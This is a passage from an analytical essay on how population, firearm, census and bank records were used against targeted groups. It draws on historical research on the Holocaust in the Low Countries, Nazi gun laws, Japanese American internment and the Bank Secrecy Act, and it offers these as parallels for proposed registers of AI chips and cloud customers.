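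Death rates also varied within Belgium. The Germans and their helpers killed 65 per cent of the Jews of Antwerp, compared with 42 per cent in Charleroi, 37 per cent in Brussels and 35 per cent in Liège. Antwerp's city government hired forty temporary workers, who copied changes from the population register to the cards in the Jewish register every day. According to the historian Lieven Saerens, one reason for Antwerp's higher death rate was that the city had registered foreign Jews earlier and recorded more precisely who collected the yellow star in June 1942. The historians Benoît Majerus and Xavier Rousseaux add that the Antwerp police were less reluctant than the Brussels police to help round people up. The comparison is some evidence that better records increased the number of victims, but the greater cooperation of Antwerp's police may also explain part of the difference.

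Croes and Tammes worked out survival rates in the Netherlands town by town. They digitised surviving registration lists with 126,619 names from 306 municipalities and matched them against a memorial book of the dead, using date of birth and the first two letters of each name. A spelling mistake or wrong date could make a victim look like a survivor, which probably explains why their overall survival rate of 29.6 per cent is slightly above the accepted 27.1 per cent.

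Jewish survival rates varied widely across the Netherlands. In the provinces of Drenthe and Groningen, 20 and 22 per cent of Jews survived, against 51 per cent in Utrecht and 56 per cent in Zeeland. Among towns with at least a hundred Jewish residents, survival ranged from 12 per cent in Winschoten to 68 per cent in Blaricum. Croes's *De zesde fase?* gives an average municipal survival rate of 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 32 points. The standard deviation exaggerates the spread because it gives every municipality equal weight, including several villages with only one or two Jewish residents, where the rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

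Tammes argues that registration cannot explain why more people died in some Dutch towns than in others, because every municipality had registered its Jews in the same way. He considers this stronger evidence against registration as a useful aid than the comparison between countries. He adds that Zeeland, despite its early start, had the highest survival rate of any province, though its lists contain only 174 people. Croes concludes that Jews were not doomed as soon as they had registered, and rules out near-complete registration as an explanation of the low national survival rate.

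The differences in death rates between Dutch towns refute the idea that registration alone decided people's fate, but they cannot measure an effect that was the same everywhere. If registration had raised the death rate by fifteen points in every town, the towns would still have differed as much as they did, and comparing them would show no effect of registration.

Blom raised a related objection in his review of Croes and Tammes's work, *Geschiedenis, sociale wetenschappen, bezettingstijd en jodenvervolging*. He praised their local figures as the best available but thought they dismissed national causes too quickly, since local research would be just as valuable if national factors also mattered. Croes replied by asking where the local variation came from if the registers were so important. Other causes working alongside the registers could have produced it, so the variation does not show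 that the registers were unimportant.

Croes and Tammes found some of those other causes in the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish residents. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German, and higher where more Catholics lived or more Jews had converted to Christianity. Converts had contacts outside the Jewish community, which could also help other Jews. Survival was lower in the district of Groningen, which had the most violent regional bureau of the Security Police, than in districts with moderately violent bureaus, but districts with the least violent bureaus did not differ significantly from Groningen.

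Croes thinks the hunt for people in hiding deserves more attention than the registers. He estimates that at least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium, about as many hid and the police caught at most 8,240. Griffioen and Zeller put the share caught in the Netherlands nearer a third, because the 12,000 includes people arrested for other offences, such as breaking the curfew. A registered address was of limited use once someone had left it, so the police had to rely on informers, searches and identity checks.

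### What an address was worth

Tammes found no statistical support for the idea that registration aided persecution, but he also writes that the high Dutch death toll seems partly due to it, since the deportations relied on registered addresses. These conclusions are compatible because the first rests on a weak comparison between countries and the second on how officials and police used the records.

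From September 1942, about half of the Jews whom the Germans ordered to report for transport did not appear, although they risked being sent to the Mauthausen concentration camp. The police then had to fetch them, which required knowing where they lived. In Amsterdam, where about three-quarters of the Jewish population died, police under the collaborating chief commissioner Tulp had the addresses and took thousands of people from their homes in the evening.

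A registered address helped the perpetrators find people only while they stayed there. In October 1943 the SS officer Theodor Dannecker went into a Jewish quarter of Rome with a stolen membership list of the Jewish community, a list of names from the Interior Ministry and a map. Rumours of the operation had circulated for days, and many people had already fled or hidden.

The Germans arrested Jews in the Dutch towns of Enschede and Hengelo in September 1941, ten months before the deportations began, and sent them to Mauthausen. News of their deaths soon followed. The historian Marjolein Schenkel argues that this shock led the Enschede branch of the Jewish Council to urge people to hide, with help from a group around the clergyman Overduin. Just over half the Jews of both towns survived. Croes and Tammes tested whether early raids had this effect across the country and found no significant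 difference, so local leadership may have mattered more than the warning.

Registration was not necessary for mass murder, and it did not make death certain. It probably increased the number of deaths in the Netherlands by making it easier to summon people and to fetch those who stayed at home. Nobody can say by how much, because that would require comparing registered Jews with unregistered ones in the same towns, and almost all had registered.

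## Firearm registers in Germany and the disarming of Jews in 1938

In the early 1930s German authorities began to register people's weapons to curb political street violence. These lists are the closest parallel to a register of AI chips, because they recorded who held dangerous objects and the government justified them on grounds of public safety. The Nazis inherited the lists in 1933, and in 1938 they disarmed Germany's Jews. The American gun-rights lawyer Stephen Halbrook argues in *Arms in the Hands of Jews Are a Danger to Public Safety* (2009) that police used the lists to do this.

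### What the 1928 law put on record

A decree of January 1919 ordered Germans to surrender all firearms, but many ignored it. In 1928 parliament replaced it with a licensing system (Halbrook, 2000, *Nazi Firearms Law and the Disarming of the German Jews*). From October that year, people needed a police permit to acquire a firearm or ammunition, and another to carry a gun in public. Police could give permits only to people whose reliability was not in doubt. The law barred "gypsies" from having firearms at all.

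After each purchase, the seller sent the buyer's used permit to the police. Dealers also wrote the buyer's name and address in a bound book that police could inspect on demand. Dealers had to keep each book for twenty years after the last entry.

Keeping a gun at home required no permit unless the owner had a large stock, such as more than five firearms of the same type. The law therefore gave police no record of the pistols that soldiers had brought home from the First World War. Kuenzer, the official who explained the law in the press, conceded that a possession permit would have given the police the best control, but he thought it would encourage people to denounce their neighbours and would be useless in practice.

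### The emergency decree of 1931

In 1931 German authorities discovered plans for a Nazi takeover written by Werner Best, later a senior Gestapo official. Under the plans, the Nazis would execute anyone who refused to surrender their guns within 24 hours. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, describes gun registration as a reaction to such threats.

An emergency decree of 8 December 1931 allowed the German states to make owners register firearms, ammunition and weapons such as daggers. Where a state did so, the police could also take weapons into custody if "public security and order" required it, and owners had to hand them over on demand. Anyone who failed to register or surrender a weapon faced at least three months in prison. Because the decree provided for both the lists and the power to confiscate, a later government would need no new law to use them. Many jurisdictions,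 mostly urban, adopted registration, according to a review of a later book by Halbrook in The Washington Times (2013).

In February 1932 the Reich Interior Ministry warned the states that the firearm registers must not fall into the hands of "radical elements" during local disturbances. It recommended storing them in central district offices instead of individual police precincts. This would have protected the registers from a mob that stormed a police station, but not from a party that took over the ministry, as the Nazis did a year later. Central storage might even have made the registers easier for the new government to use.

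The lists were also least complete for the radicals the government most needed to track. An official in Königsberg remarked privately that only decent and peaceable people had registered their weapons and that the radicals had registered nothing. The gunmakers' and dealers' association complained that the rules disarmed law-abiding people while smugglers supplied the extremists.

### Permits and searches after 1933

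Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 15 February Hermann Göring, who controlled the Prussian police, ordered officials to compile special lists of people with firearm licences. His order is the clearest surviving evidence that the Nazis used older files to list gun owners, but it covered licence holders, not everyone who had registered a weapon under the 1931 decree.

In April the police president of Breslau ordered Jews to surrender their permits to carry arms and shooting licences, because Jews "cannot be regarded as trustworthy". This reason echoed the reliability test in the 1928 law. In 1935 Best, by then the Gestapo's chief legal adviser, told police to consult the Gestapo before granting a weapons permit to any Jew.

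Other operations apparently did not depend on lists. Police and storm troopers searched Albert Einstein's house for a supposed arms cache and found a bread knife. In a Jewish quarter of Berlin they closed off the streets, stopped pedestrians and searched the houses.

### The 1938 weapons law and Harcourt's reply

American opponents of gun control have often said that Hitler imposed registration so that he could confiscate everyone's guns. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, in *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws* (2004), tested this by comparing the 1928 law with the weapons law of March 1938. He found that the Nazi law relaxed the rules for most Germans:

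- Buyers now needed a permit only for handguns, and no longer for rifles, shotguns or ammunition.
- The minimum age fell from 20 to 18.
- Permits to carry a gun lasted three years instead of one.
- Holders of annual hunting permits and more Nazi officials no longer needed a permit to acquire a gun.
- Dealers had to keep their books for ten years instead of twenty.

The law also excluded Jews from making or selling guns, but did not yet forbid them to own any. An explanatory note to a 1933 draft had set out the reasoning that the government could relax the rules for the loyal population once no "enemies" of the state had weapons.

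Harcourt concluded that the Nazis favoured less gun control for Germans they trusted, while disarming and murdering Jews. He called this a preliminary reading and asked historians to do more research. He also found that a popular quotation in which Hitler praises "full gun registration" is probably fake. A news database search returned 115 references to it.

Halbrook agrees that the 1938 law lifted some restrictions, but he puts more weight on how both laws let police decide who was reliable enough to be armed. Harcourt's article refutes the claim that Hitler disarmed the whole population, but it leaves open whether police used the older lists against Jews. It does not discuss the 1931 decree, and it came out before Halbrook published the Berlin arrest reports.

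### Berlin in autumn 1938

Halbrook found three arrest reports from October 1938 in a Berlin archive file on house searches of Jews. One concerns Alfred Flatow, a 69-year-old who had won gymnastics gold medals for Germany at the 1896 Olympics. On 4 October, police confiscated his revolver with 22 rounds, two pocket pistols, a dagger and 31 knuckledusters. They recorded his political affiliation as "Jew". According to the report, he had registered the weapons at Police Station 13 on 26 January 1932.

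Ten minutes later, the same station recorded the arrest of Julius Ignatz Gold, who had registered his Walther pistol in February 1932. The police handed both men to the Gestapo. The Germans deported Flatow to Theresienstadt in October 1942, and he starved to death there that December.

The third man, Alois Adler, had left his hunting gun with an acquaintance so that police would not find it in a house search. He admitted this when they questioned him. His report does not mention registration.

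On 9 November, newspapers published an announcement by Berlin's police president, Count Helldorf, that his force had taken 1,702 firearms, 2,569 stabbing and cutting weapons and about 20,000 rounds of ammunition from the city's Jews in recent weeks. The Kristallnacht pogrom began that night. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the German police, then forbade Jews to possess any weapon, and the interior minister issued a formal ban on 11 November.

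### What the arrest reports prove

The reports on Flatow and Gold show that police knew about the 1932 registrations when they wrote up the arrests, but not that the lists led police to either man. Both reports give the police station's address as the scene of the crime, and Halbrook himself thinks Flatow was there to surrender his weapons. This fits Helldorf's announcement that police stations told Jews about the measure and that nearly all the weapons were handed in voluntarily.

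The police may have learned of Flatow's registration from Flatow himself. The report includes the words "Bescheinigung liegt vor", which Halbrook translates as "Written confirmation is there" and takes to mean that the record was still at Station 13. The German can equally mean that a certificate had been produced. Flatow was carrying a briefcase of documents, and Halbrook suggests that his registration papers may have been among them. If so, the officer could have copied the date from those papers.

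Halbrook goes further and argues that the regime matched the lists of gun owners with its records of Jews. The police could have done this even if the weapons lists did not record religion, by comparing the names with census records or with the registration of Jews that the government ordered in July 1938. But Halbrook cites no order for such a comparison and no resulting list. He writes only that police stations "perhaps" received a list of firearms registered to Jews. No one knows, either, how many of the 1,702 firearms were on the 1932 lists.

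Registration may have disarmed Jews less directly. Those who had registered a gun had good reason to think the police would come for it, so they may have surrendered it without anyone checking the register. Many Dutch Jews declared their ancestry in 1941 for a similar reason.

Helldorf may also have relied on the 1931 decree for legal authority. He justified the seizures by "public security and order", the condition the decree set for confiscation. Halbrook regards this as proof that Helldorf was using the decree's powers, although the officers who arrested Flatow and Gold cited no law.

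Elsewhere police searched without knowing what they would find. In Dresden they asked the retired professor Victor Klemperer whether he had any weapons, then searched his house for hours. They found his old army sabre in the attic but not his bayonet. In Berlin, six men who ransacked another home missed an army revolver in a bedroom drawer. The Munich Gestapo did not order a list of all weapons that had belonged to Jews until December, after the confiscations.

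It is also uncertain how much difference the guns could have made. Halbrook argues that the Nazis must have feared armed Jews, since the Gestapo was still ordering searches of deportees' homes for weapons in 1942. He also points to the Warsaw ghetto fighters, who held off German troops in 1943 with very few weapons. But he notes that the Berlin seizures included little more than ten rounds per firearm, which suggests that many of the guns were souvenirs or heirlooms. In 2008 several religious and secular organisations told the US Supreme Court that arming a persecuted minority would not have restored democracy against a larger armed mob.

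### The American ban on a federal registry

American politicians were drawing lessons from Germany before the war ended. A 1941 law on requisitioning property for national defence prohibited the government from seizing or registering private firearms. The House committee that reported on the bill referred to "totalitarian and dictatorial nations" that were destroying personal rights.

In 1968 Congress considered a national gun registry. Representative John Dingell compared the proposal to Nazi Germany, and Senator Joseph Tydings denied that registration was connected to the Nazi takeover. A Library of Congress study, which focused on the countries Germany occupied, found no reference to the Germans using registration lists to collect firearms, but could not rule it out. Congress rejected the registry, and that year's Gun Control Act left sales records with licensed dealers.

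The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 wrote the ban into law by prohibiting new federal regulations that would move dealers' records to a government facility or set up a system for registering firearms, their owners or their sales. Machine guns and a few other weapons remain in a separate federal register that dates from 1934. States can still keep their own records. In 2004 Harcourt counted 21 states with laws on recording gun sales, three of which collected the information centrally, while Hawaii and the District of Columbia required registration.

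### Tracing a gun without a registry

When police find a pistol at a crime scene, they send its serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The bureau asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the pistol, then asks the wholesaler which shop bought it. The shop looks through its files for the buyer's name. If the shop has closed, its records should be at the bureau's tracing centre in West Virginia, where staff look through scanned pages that they cannot search by the buyer's name.

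An urgent trace takes about a day, and a routine one can take a week or more. The bureau now handles more than half a million requests a year. Even a successful trace usually ends with the gun's first retail buyer, because federal law does not require private sellers to keep records. If the gun has changed hands since, detectives have to follow it from owner to owner.

A registry that included resales could let police identify a gun's latest recorded owner in minutes. It could also help them notice someone buying guns for traffickers, or find out whether a person who has just lost the right to own a gun still has one. California, which keeps its own sales records, uses them to identify such people and sends agents to collect their guns.

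Supporters of the ban reply that a registry would miss the most dangerous owners, since thieves and traffickers would not report their guns. The Königsberg official made the same complaint in 1932. Supporters of the ban also argue that democracies can confiscate guns. New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967, and when it banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1991, it told registered owners to surrender them, disable them or move them out of the city. Supporters of registration see this as ordinary enforcement of a law passed by elected officials, while opponents see it as the outcome they had predicted.

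Under the American system, officials can trace a gun to its buyer, but they can't easily find out which members of a group own guns, because they would need the files of tens of thousands of dealers. The weak point is the tracing centre, whose collection of records grows whenever a shop closes. Software could turn its hundreds of millions of scanned pages into a searchable list of buyers. The main obstacles are the 1986 act and the conditions Congress has attached to the bureau's funding, and Congress could repeal both.

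## United States census records and the internment of Japanese Americans

People answered the 1940 census under a law that banned any use of their answers against them. In March 1942, Congress lifted that protection through the Second War Powers Act, which let federal agencies request the answers for use in the war. By then the army was preparing to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, and census officials had already given it detailed tables without names. Congress could similarly repeal the laws that prevent a federal gun registry.

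### The promise to respondents

President William Howard Taft's proclamation for the 1910 census promised that the census had nothing to do with taxation, military service or law enforcement, and that answering could harm no one. Later census proclamations repeated his words, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*.

At first no law backed this promise for ordinary people. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer (2009) explain in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* that the law in force during the First World War protected only business data. Officials therefore used individual answers from the 1910 census to investigate and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. In the 1920s the Census Bureau also regularly told tax officials the ages of children to help them tax firms that employed child labour.

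Congress closed this gap in 1929. The new census act protected individuals as well as businesses:

- The Bureau could use answers only for statistics.
- Only its sworn employees could see individual forms, and it could publish nothing that identified a person or business.
- Nobody could use the information "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates".

For the next decade the Census Bureau applied the law strictly. In 1930 another federal agency, the Women's Bureau, asked for the names, addresses and occupations of women in Rochester, New York, and the Attorney General ruled that the Census Bureau could refuse. In 1940 J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, complained that the Census Bureau had flatly turned down numerous requests about people under investigation, including one Japanese American.

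### How Congress lifted it

In late 1939 the Justice Department drafted a bill to open individual census records to the FBI and military intelligence. The census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition, and the administration dropped the bill early in 1940 because it might discourage people from answering that year's census and would look bad in an election year.

After the election the administration forced Austin to retire. *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer's 2006 reply to an article on census ethics, shows that his successor, J. C. Capt, began working to change the law within days of taking office. A bill passed the Senate in August 1941 but stalled in the House. Four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, Capt proposed getting around the law with an executive order. That failed, and the budget director kept the change out of the administration's war powers bill,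 so Capt arranged for the Commerce Department to send it to a House committee as an amendment. It became section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which took effect on 27 March 1942.

Section 1402 allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give any census record to any agency whose head requested it in writing for use "in connection with the conduct of the war". It covered records "now or hereafter in the possession" of the department, so it applied to answers people had already given under the 1929 promise and could not take back. The section lapsed in March 1947, and the 1929 rules applied again.

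Anderson and Seltzer found at least 31 requests under the new power in its first 96 days, all from economic agencies such as the War Production Board. An agency had to send a copy of its request to the government's statistical standards office only if it wanted information "of a statistical character". Agencies that wanted names in order to pursue people did not have to send one, so the most dangerous requests were the least likely to appear in that office's records.

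### Tables for the removal

The 1940 census counted 126,947 people of Japanese ancestry in the United States, about 47,000 of them born abroad (U.S. Census Bureau, *History and the Census*). In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude people from military areas. The army then removed about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes, a count that includes some 5,000 who left before they were ordered to (*Statistics on Japanese Population and Evacuation*). FBI director J. Edgar Hoover thought that nobody had made the security case for a mass evacuation. In the 1980s a federal commission blamed the removal on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

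Census staff helped the military before Congress changed the law. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) summarises archival findings from the same authors' March 2000 paper, *After Pearl Harbor*. The Bureau published its first special report on people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 it gave military authorities on the West Coast counts for individual census tracts (neighbourhood-sized areas). In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, to the army's headquarters in San Francisco. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block.

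The Bureau could produce these tables quickly because it had made a second set of punched cards for every person of Japanese ancestry. Machines could sort the cards by race as easily as Dutch clerks could pick out a card with a metal clip. In its account of the operation, the army called the 1940 census its most important single source of information before the removal.

Capt treated the law as only a minor obstacle. In January 1942 he told the Bureau's advisory committee that if the defence authorities wanted the names of missing people, he would give them further means of checking individuals. On 21 March, six days before the Second War Powers Act became law, he sent Dedrick a telegram telling him to be effective "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

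The legality of the tables is disputed. Raymond Okamura, a Japanese American writer from Berkeley, argued in a statement to the federal commission that internment was plainly a "detriment" to the people who had filled in the forms (Okamura, in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*). Vincent Barabba, the census director in 1980, replied that the detriment clause restricted only those who received identifiable records, and that the law did not stop the Bureau from releasing totals. No court had ruled on the question. On Barabba's reading, the Bureau could legally release totals that made a group easy to find, as long as it protected each person's form.

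### How a table without names guides a round-up

Seltzer and Anderson call tables for very small areas "mesodata", as distinct from national or regional totals and records of individuals. Officials can use the total for a small village in the field, but for a large city they need a breakdown by neighbourhood or block.

Take an invented city district with 40 blocks of 25 homes each. Japanese American families live in 50 of the 1,000 homes. A total for the whole district would tell soldiers only that they have a one in twenty chance of finding such a family behind any given door. A table by block tells them much more:

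| Area | Homes | Japanese American families |
|---|---|---|
| Block 7 | 25 | 20 |
| Block 8 | 25 | 16 |
| Block 15 | 25 | 9 |
| Five other blocks | 125 | 5 (one on each) |
| The remaining 32 blocks | 800 | 0 |

Soldiers would find 45 of the 50 families by knocking on the 75 doors of the first three blocks, and the other five by knocking on another 125. They could ignore the remaining 800 homes. They could also use the table to check their work. If only 18 families from block 7 turned up, they would know that two were missing and where to start looking.

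In practice the army relied mainly on orders to report. According to the glossary of the U.S. War Department's *Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast* (1943), each exclusion order covered a defined area, and the people removed from it had to register at that order's control station. Officials gave every family a number. For this, planners needed to know how many people lived inside each boundary. In the example, if families averaged four members, an order covering the first three blocks would affect 180 people, who would fill four 45-seat coaches. Officials at the control station would then collect the names missing from the table.

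Kenneth Prewitt, who headed the Census Bureau from 1998, said in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the census tables identified no one but showed which blocks to go to.

The army could probably have removed people without the census by sending orders to whole towns and making everyone of Japanese ancestry report. The tables made the operation faster and easier to plan. Prewitt judged in 2000 that they helped to "facilitate and accelerate" the removal. As with the Dutch register, nobody can say how many people would have escaped without them.

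### The list of 79 names

Seltzer and Anderson's 2000 paper left open whether the Census Bureau had also handed over names. They later found proof that it had in another department's files, and presented it in New York on 30 March 2007 in their paper *Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act (1942–1947)*.

On 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, whose department included the Secret Service, asked the Commerce Department for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Census Bureau supplied them within seven days, and the memos carry Capt's initials (*The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, Scientific American). The list had 79 names (*In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data*, Los Angeles Times, 2007).

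The Secret Service requested a list of every person of Japanese ancestry in Washington as part of an investigation into threats against Roosevelt. The case began in March 1942, when a man named Juichi Uyemoto, on a train to the Manzanar camp in California, reportedly told another passenger that they ought to have the guts to kill the president. By the time of the request, Uyemoto was in a mental hospital with schizophrenia. It is unclear whether the Secret Service put any of the 79 people on the list under surveillance.

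The disclosure was legal under section 1402. It proves that the Bureau gave out names, but not that the army received any for the West Coast, and the records contain no army request for them. Seltzer thought the speed of the reply pointed to "a well-established path", which is plausible but rests on one case. The files are incomplete, and Anderson and Seltzer believe that agencies often went directly to census officials once requests became routine. Okamura had found a July 1942 order for Dedrick to get a navy list of certain people of Japanese ancestry, because the army wanted to know where they were. No document shows what he did with it.

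The two researchers also found five later requests from law-enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI, none of them about Japanese Americans.

### The Bureau's changing account

For decades the Census Bureau cited the internment as proof that it kept personal information confidential. From the 1960 census onwards, according to Okamura, its publicity described its refusal to give the War Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans. The publicity left out the tables and Dedrick's work in San Francisco.

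Barabba conceded in December 1980 that "a different account would be appropriate in the future". He also wrote that the Bureau had no evidence that anyone had released identifiable information under the wartime act. In a 1988 publication, the Bureau still stated that the War Department could not obtain the names because the law forbade it.

In March 2000, after Seltzer and Anderson's first paper, Prewitt apologised and acknowledged that senior staff had "proactively cooperated with the internment". He also acknowledged that some of the Bureau's documents had made it look as if it had protected Japanese Americans' rights. He left open whether the Bureau had disclosed individuals' names. When the 2007 paper came out, Prewitt, by then a professor, called the evidence convincing. The Bureau's spokeswoman, Christa Jones, stressed that the disclosures had been legal and that protections were now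 much stronger.

Louis Kincannon, the Bureau's director from 2002 to 2008, later objected to any suggestion of a cover-up. His *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (Kincannon, 2009) cites two lists of the Bureau's war work from December 1942, held in its own archived files, that include disclosures of individual records on people and businesses. The lists count against the idea that officials destroyed the evidence, but they also contradict what Barabba wrote in 1980.

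### Arab Americans after 2001

In 2004 it emerged that the Census Bureau had prepared tables for the Department of Homeland Security that counted Arab Americans by five-digit ZIP code, based on the ancestry question in the 2000 census. Anderson and Seltzer date the release to 2003, while Jones dates it to 2002. The department said it needed to know which languages to use on airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer considered absurd. The tables contained no names, and the Bureau pointed out that the underlying figures were already public. Nobody has shown that officials used the tables against anyone.

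Anyone could in principle obtain the figures, but the Bureau's staff sorted them by group and area. Critics immediately compared this with 1942. In August 2004 the Bureau began to require a senior official's approval before staff could prepare special tables on sensitive groups for law-enforcement or intelligence agencies. This rule makes it harder to grant such a request quietly, but a director who supported the request, as Capt would have done, could still approve it.

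The Bureau also alters its data to hide individuals, for instance by swapping some households with similar ones in other areas before publishing tables. In the invented district, swapping might hide the single family on one of the five outlying blocks. It would not hide the 20 families on block 7, because the method is designed to protect people who stand out and has to preserve the overall pattern for the table to be useful.

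### The law in 2026

Title 13 of the US Code took over the 1929 protections in 1954 and still governs census answers in 2026. Congress and the courts have strengthened those protections since the war. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that companies had to give a regulator their own copies of census forms, and Congress changed the law the next year to protect the copies. Anderson notes that a 1976 act removed most of the Bureau's remaining authority to release individual records. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that even the Bureau's address lists were confidential, so local governments could not obtain them to challenge their census counts. Immigration officials have recently obtained tax and health records, but other laws cover those.

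The law has also kept confidential census answers from the police. In August 1980 four FBI agents arrived at the census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize completed questionnaires, because they suspected staff of faking some of them. An employee told them that the warrant did not override census law and alerted her superiors. Barabba reached the FBI's director, and they agreed to lock the forms in a room with two locks. The FBI held one key and a census official the other, and only sworn census staff could go in. The Bureau then re-interviewed the households itself and gave the FBI a report on the discrepancies without any confidential answers.

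Title 13 is still an ordinary statute, so a majority in each house of Congress and the president's signature could suspend it, as in 1942. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress similarly used Section 508 of the Patriot Act to open individual survey records at the National Center for Education Statistics to terrorism investigators. Kincannon accepted that laws may change in a crisis.

An ordinary statute therefore protects records best against the requests officials make in normal times. From 1929 to 1941, the census law gave the Bureau grounds to refuse such requests and forced the Justice Department to argue publicly for access or give up. A statute is much weaker when most politicians agree that there is an emergency and that one group is to blame, which is when that group most needs protection. Much also depends on who runs the agency, since Austin and Capt used their position in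 opposite ways under the same law.

Okamura doubted that criminal penalties would help, because the Attorney General was part of the government that interned people and was not going to prosecute the census director. He suggested moving all identifiable records into the custody of the federal courts, so that a president could not simply order their release. That would add an obstacle, but Congress would have to create the arrangement by statute and could later repeal it.

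Seltzer and Anderson consider the ultimate safeguard to be not collecting or keeping the attribute that could be used to sort people, because no later law can release data that was never recorded. The Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register soon after the war. But the United States uses census data on race to enforce the Voting Rights Act, and some of the strongest supporters of detailed race and ancestry questions have been advocates for the groups that such data could expose.

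## Bank customer records and their spread to other uses

Congress barred the use of census answers against the people who gave them, but since 1970 it has made banks keep records on their customers so that investigators can use them. These records were meant for policing from the start, and the system has since expanded to cover more offences, agencies and customers. Proposed identity checks on cloud-computing customers copy the bank rules.

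### What banks must record and report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 mainly to catch tax evaders with secret foreign accounts and criminals who dealt in cash. Under the act, people and institutions had to report cash transactions above $10,000, movements of more than $10,000 in currency across the US border, and foreign financial accounts, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

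The general duty to check identities came later, from the Patriot Act of 2001 and regulations issued in 2003. Suppose a woman opens an account for her new bakery. The bank must:

- take her name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a Social Security number or, for a foreigner, a passport number
- verify these details against a document such as a driving licence, or a source such as a credit agency
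- find out, if the bakery is a company, who owns a quarter or more of it and who controls it
- keep her identifying details for five years after the account closes

The bank must then monitor how the customer uses her account. If she deposits $11,000 in cash, the bank files a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. If she deposits $6,000 in cash at each of two branches on the same day, the bank must add the deposits together and report them too. The form has 57 fields, including her name, address and identification number.

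If a customer deposits $9,500 in cash every day for a week, the bank will probably file a suspicious activity report. Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and it is a crime to split up deposits to avoid that report, even if the money was earned legally. Banks must also generally file a suspicious activity report on any suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. They cannot legally tell the customer about the report, and no judge reviews it.

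The reports go into one central database, but the identity records stay with the banks. Investigators can search those records for a named suspect. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, FinCEN sends the name to thousands of institutions, which look for matching accounts and transactions. In the 2025 fiscal year it sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 people and firms, and received 64,259 positive responses, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Congress created this power after the September 2001 attacks to deal with both terrorism and money laundering, but only 58 of the 1,065 requests concerned terrorism.

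### United States v. Miller

In 1973 federal agents were investigating Mitch Miller for running an untaxed whiskey distillery in Georgia. They subpoenaed his two banks, which supplied copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. Miller argued that the agents had violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. He pointed out that the Bank Secrecy Act had forced the banks to keep the copies.

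The Supreme Court ruled against Miller in 1976 by seven votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the papers were the banks' own business records and that Miller had voluntarily shown their contents to bank staff. Powell wrote that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass the information to the government. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that sharing it was hardly voluntary, since nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account.

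*United States v. Miller* left bank customers with little constitutional protection, so Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The act usually requires federal agencies to notify a customer before they obtain bank records, and it lets the customer object in court. But it exempts the reports that banks must file by law, and it does not bind state or local police. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone-location records, but it left *Miller* in place for bank records.

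### From tax evasion to sanctions

Congress added new targets to the system about once a decade.

| Year | Change | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Bank Secrecy Act requires records and reports | Tax evasion and organised crime |
| 1986 | Congress makes money laundering a crime, as part of an anti-drug law | The drug trade |
| 1992 | Congress authorises suspicious activity reports | Any suspected crime |
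| 2001 | Patriot Act adds identity checks and searches for named suspects | Terrorism |
| 2021 | Anti-Money Laundering Act takes effect and restates the purposes of the system | Laundering, terrorism, tax evasion and fraud |

The 1970 Bank Secrecy Act already covered records useful in "criminal, tax, or regulatory" investigations. Congress could fit almost any new offence within a purpose that broad, so limiting the records to that purpose did little to restrain officials.

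Banks also need to know who their customers are to apply economic sanctions, since they must freeze the property of anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list. FinCEN uses suspicious activity reports to trace sanctions evasion, and from them it identified about $9 billion in possible Iranian "shadow banking" payments in 2024 (Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*).

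Other uses follow the government's priorities. Financial institutions filed 1,246 reports in 2024 that identified about $1.4 billion in suspected fentanyl dealing, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues analysis of fentanyl-related BSA reports* (2025). The law firm Orrick (August 2026) described a FinCEN analysis of reports on suspected human smuggling, in which one warning sign was money sent along known migration routes. A migrant who sends wages home could easily match that description.

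Changing a definition can also widen the system. In January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order under which the government classes drug cartels as terrorist organisations. The FBI now lists a "foreign terrorist organization" programme for organised crime among the programmes that use bank reports. Officials could already use the reports against drug traffickers, so the new label changed little here, but it could extend powers that apply only to terrorism.

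The reporting duty has also grown without any new decision. Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that an equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about $72,880 and would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 per cent. Koops might call this growth rather than creep, because the reports still do the same kind of thing, but nobody has had to justify extending them to payments that are ever smaller in real terms.

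### How many reports investigators use

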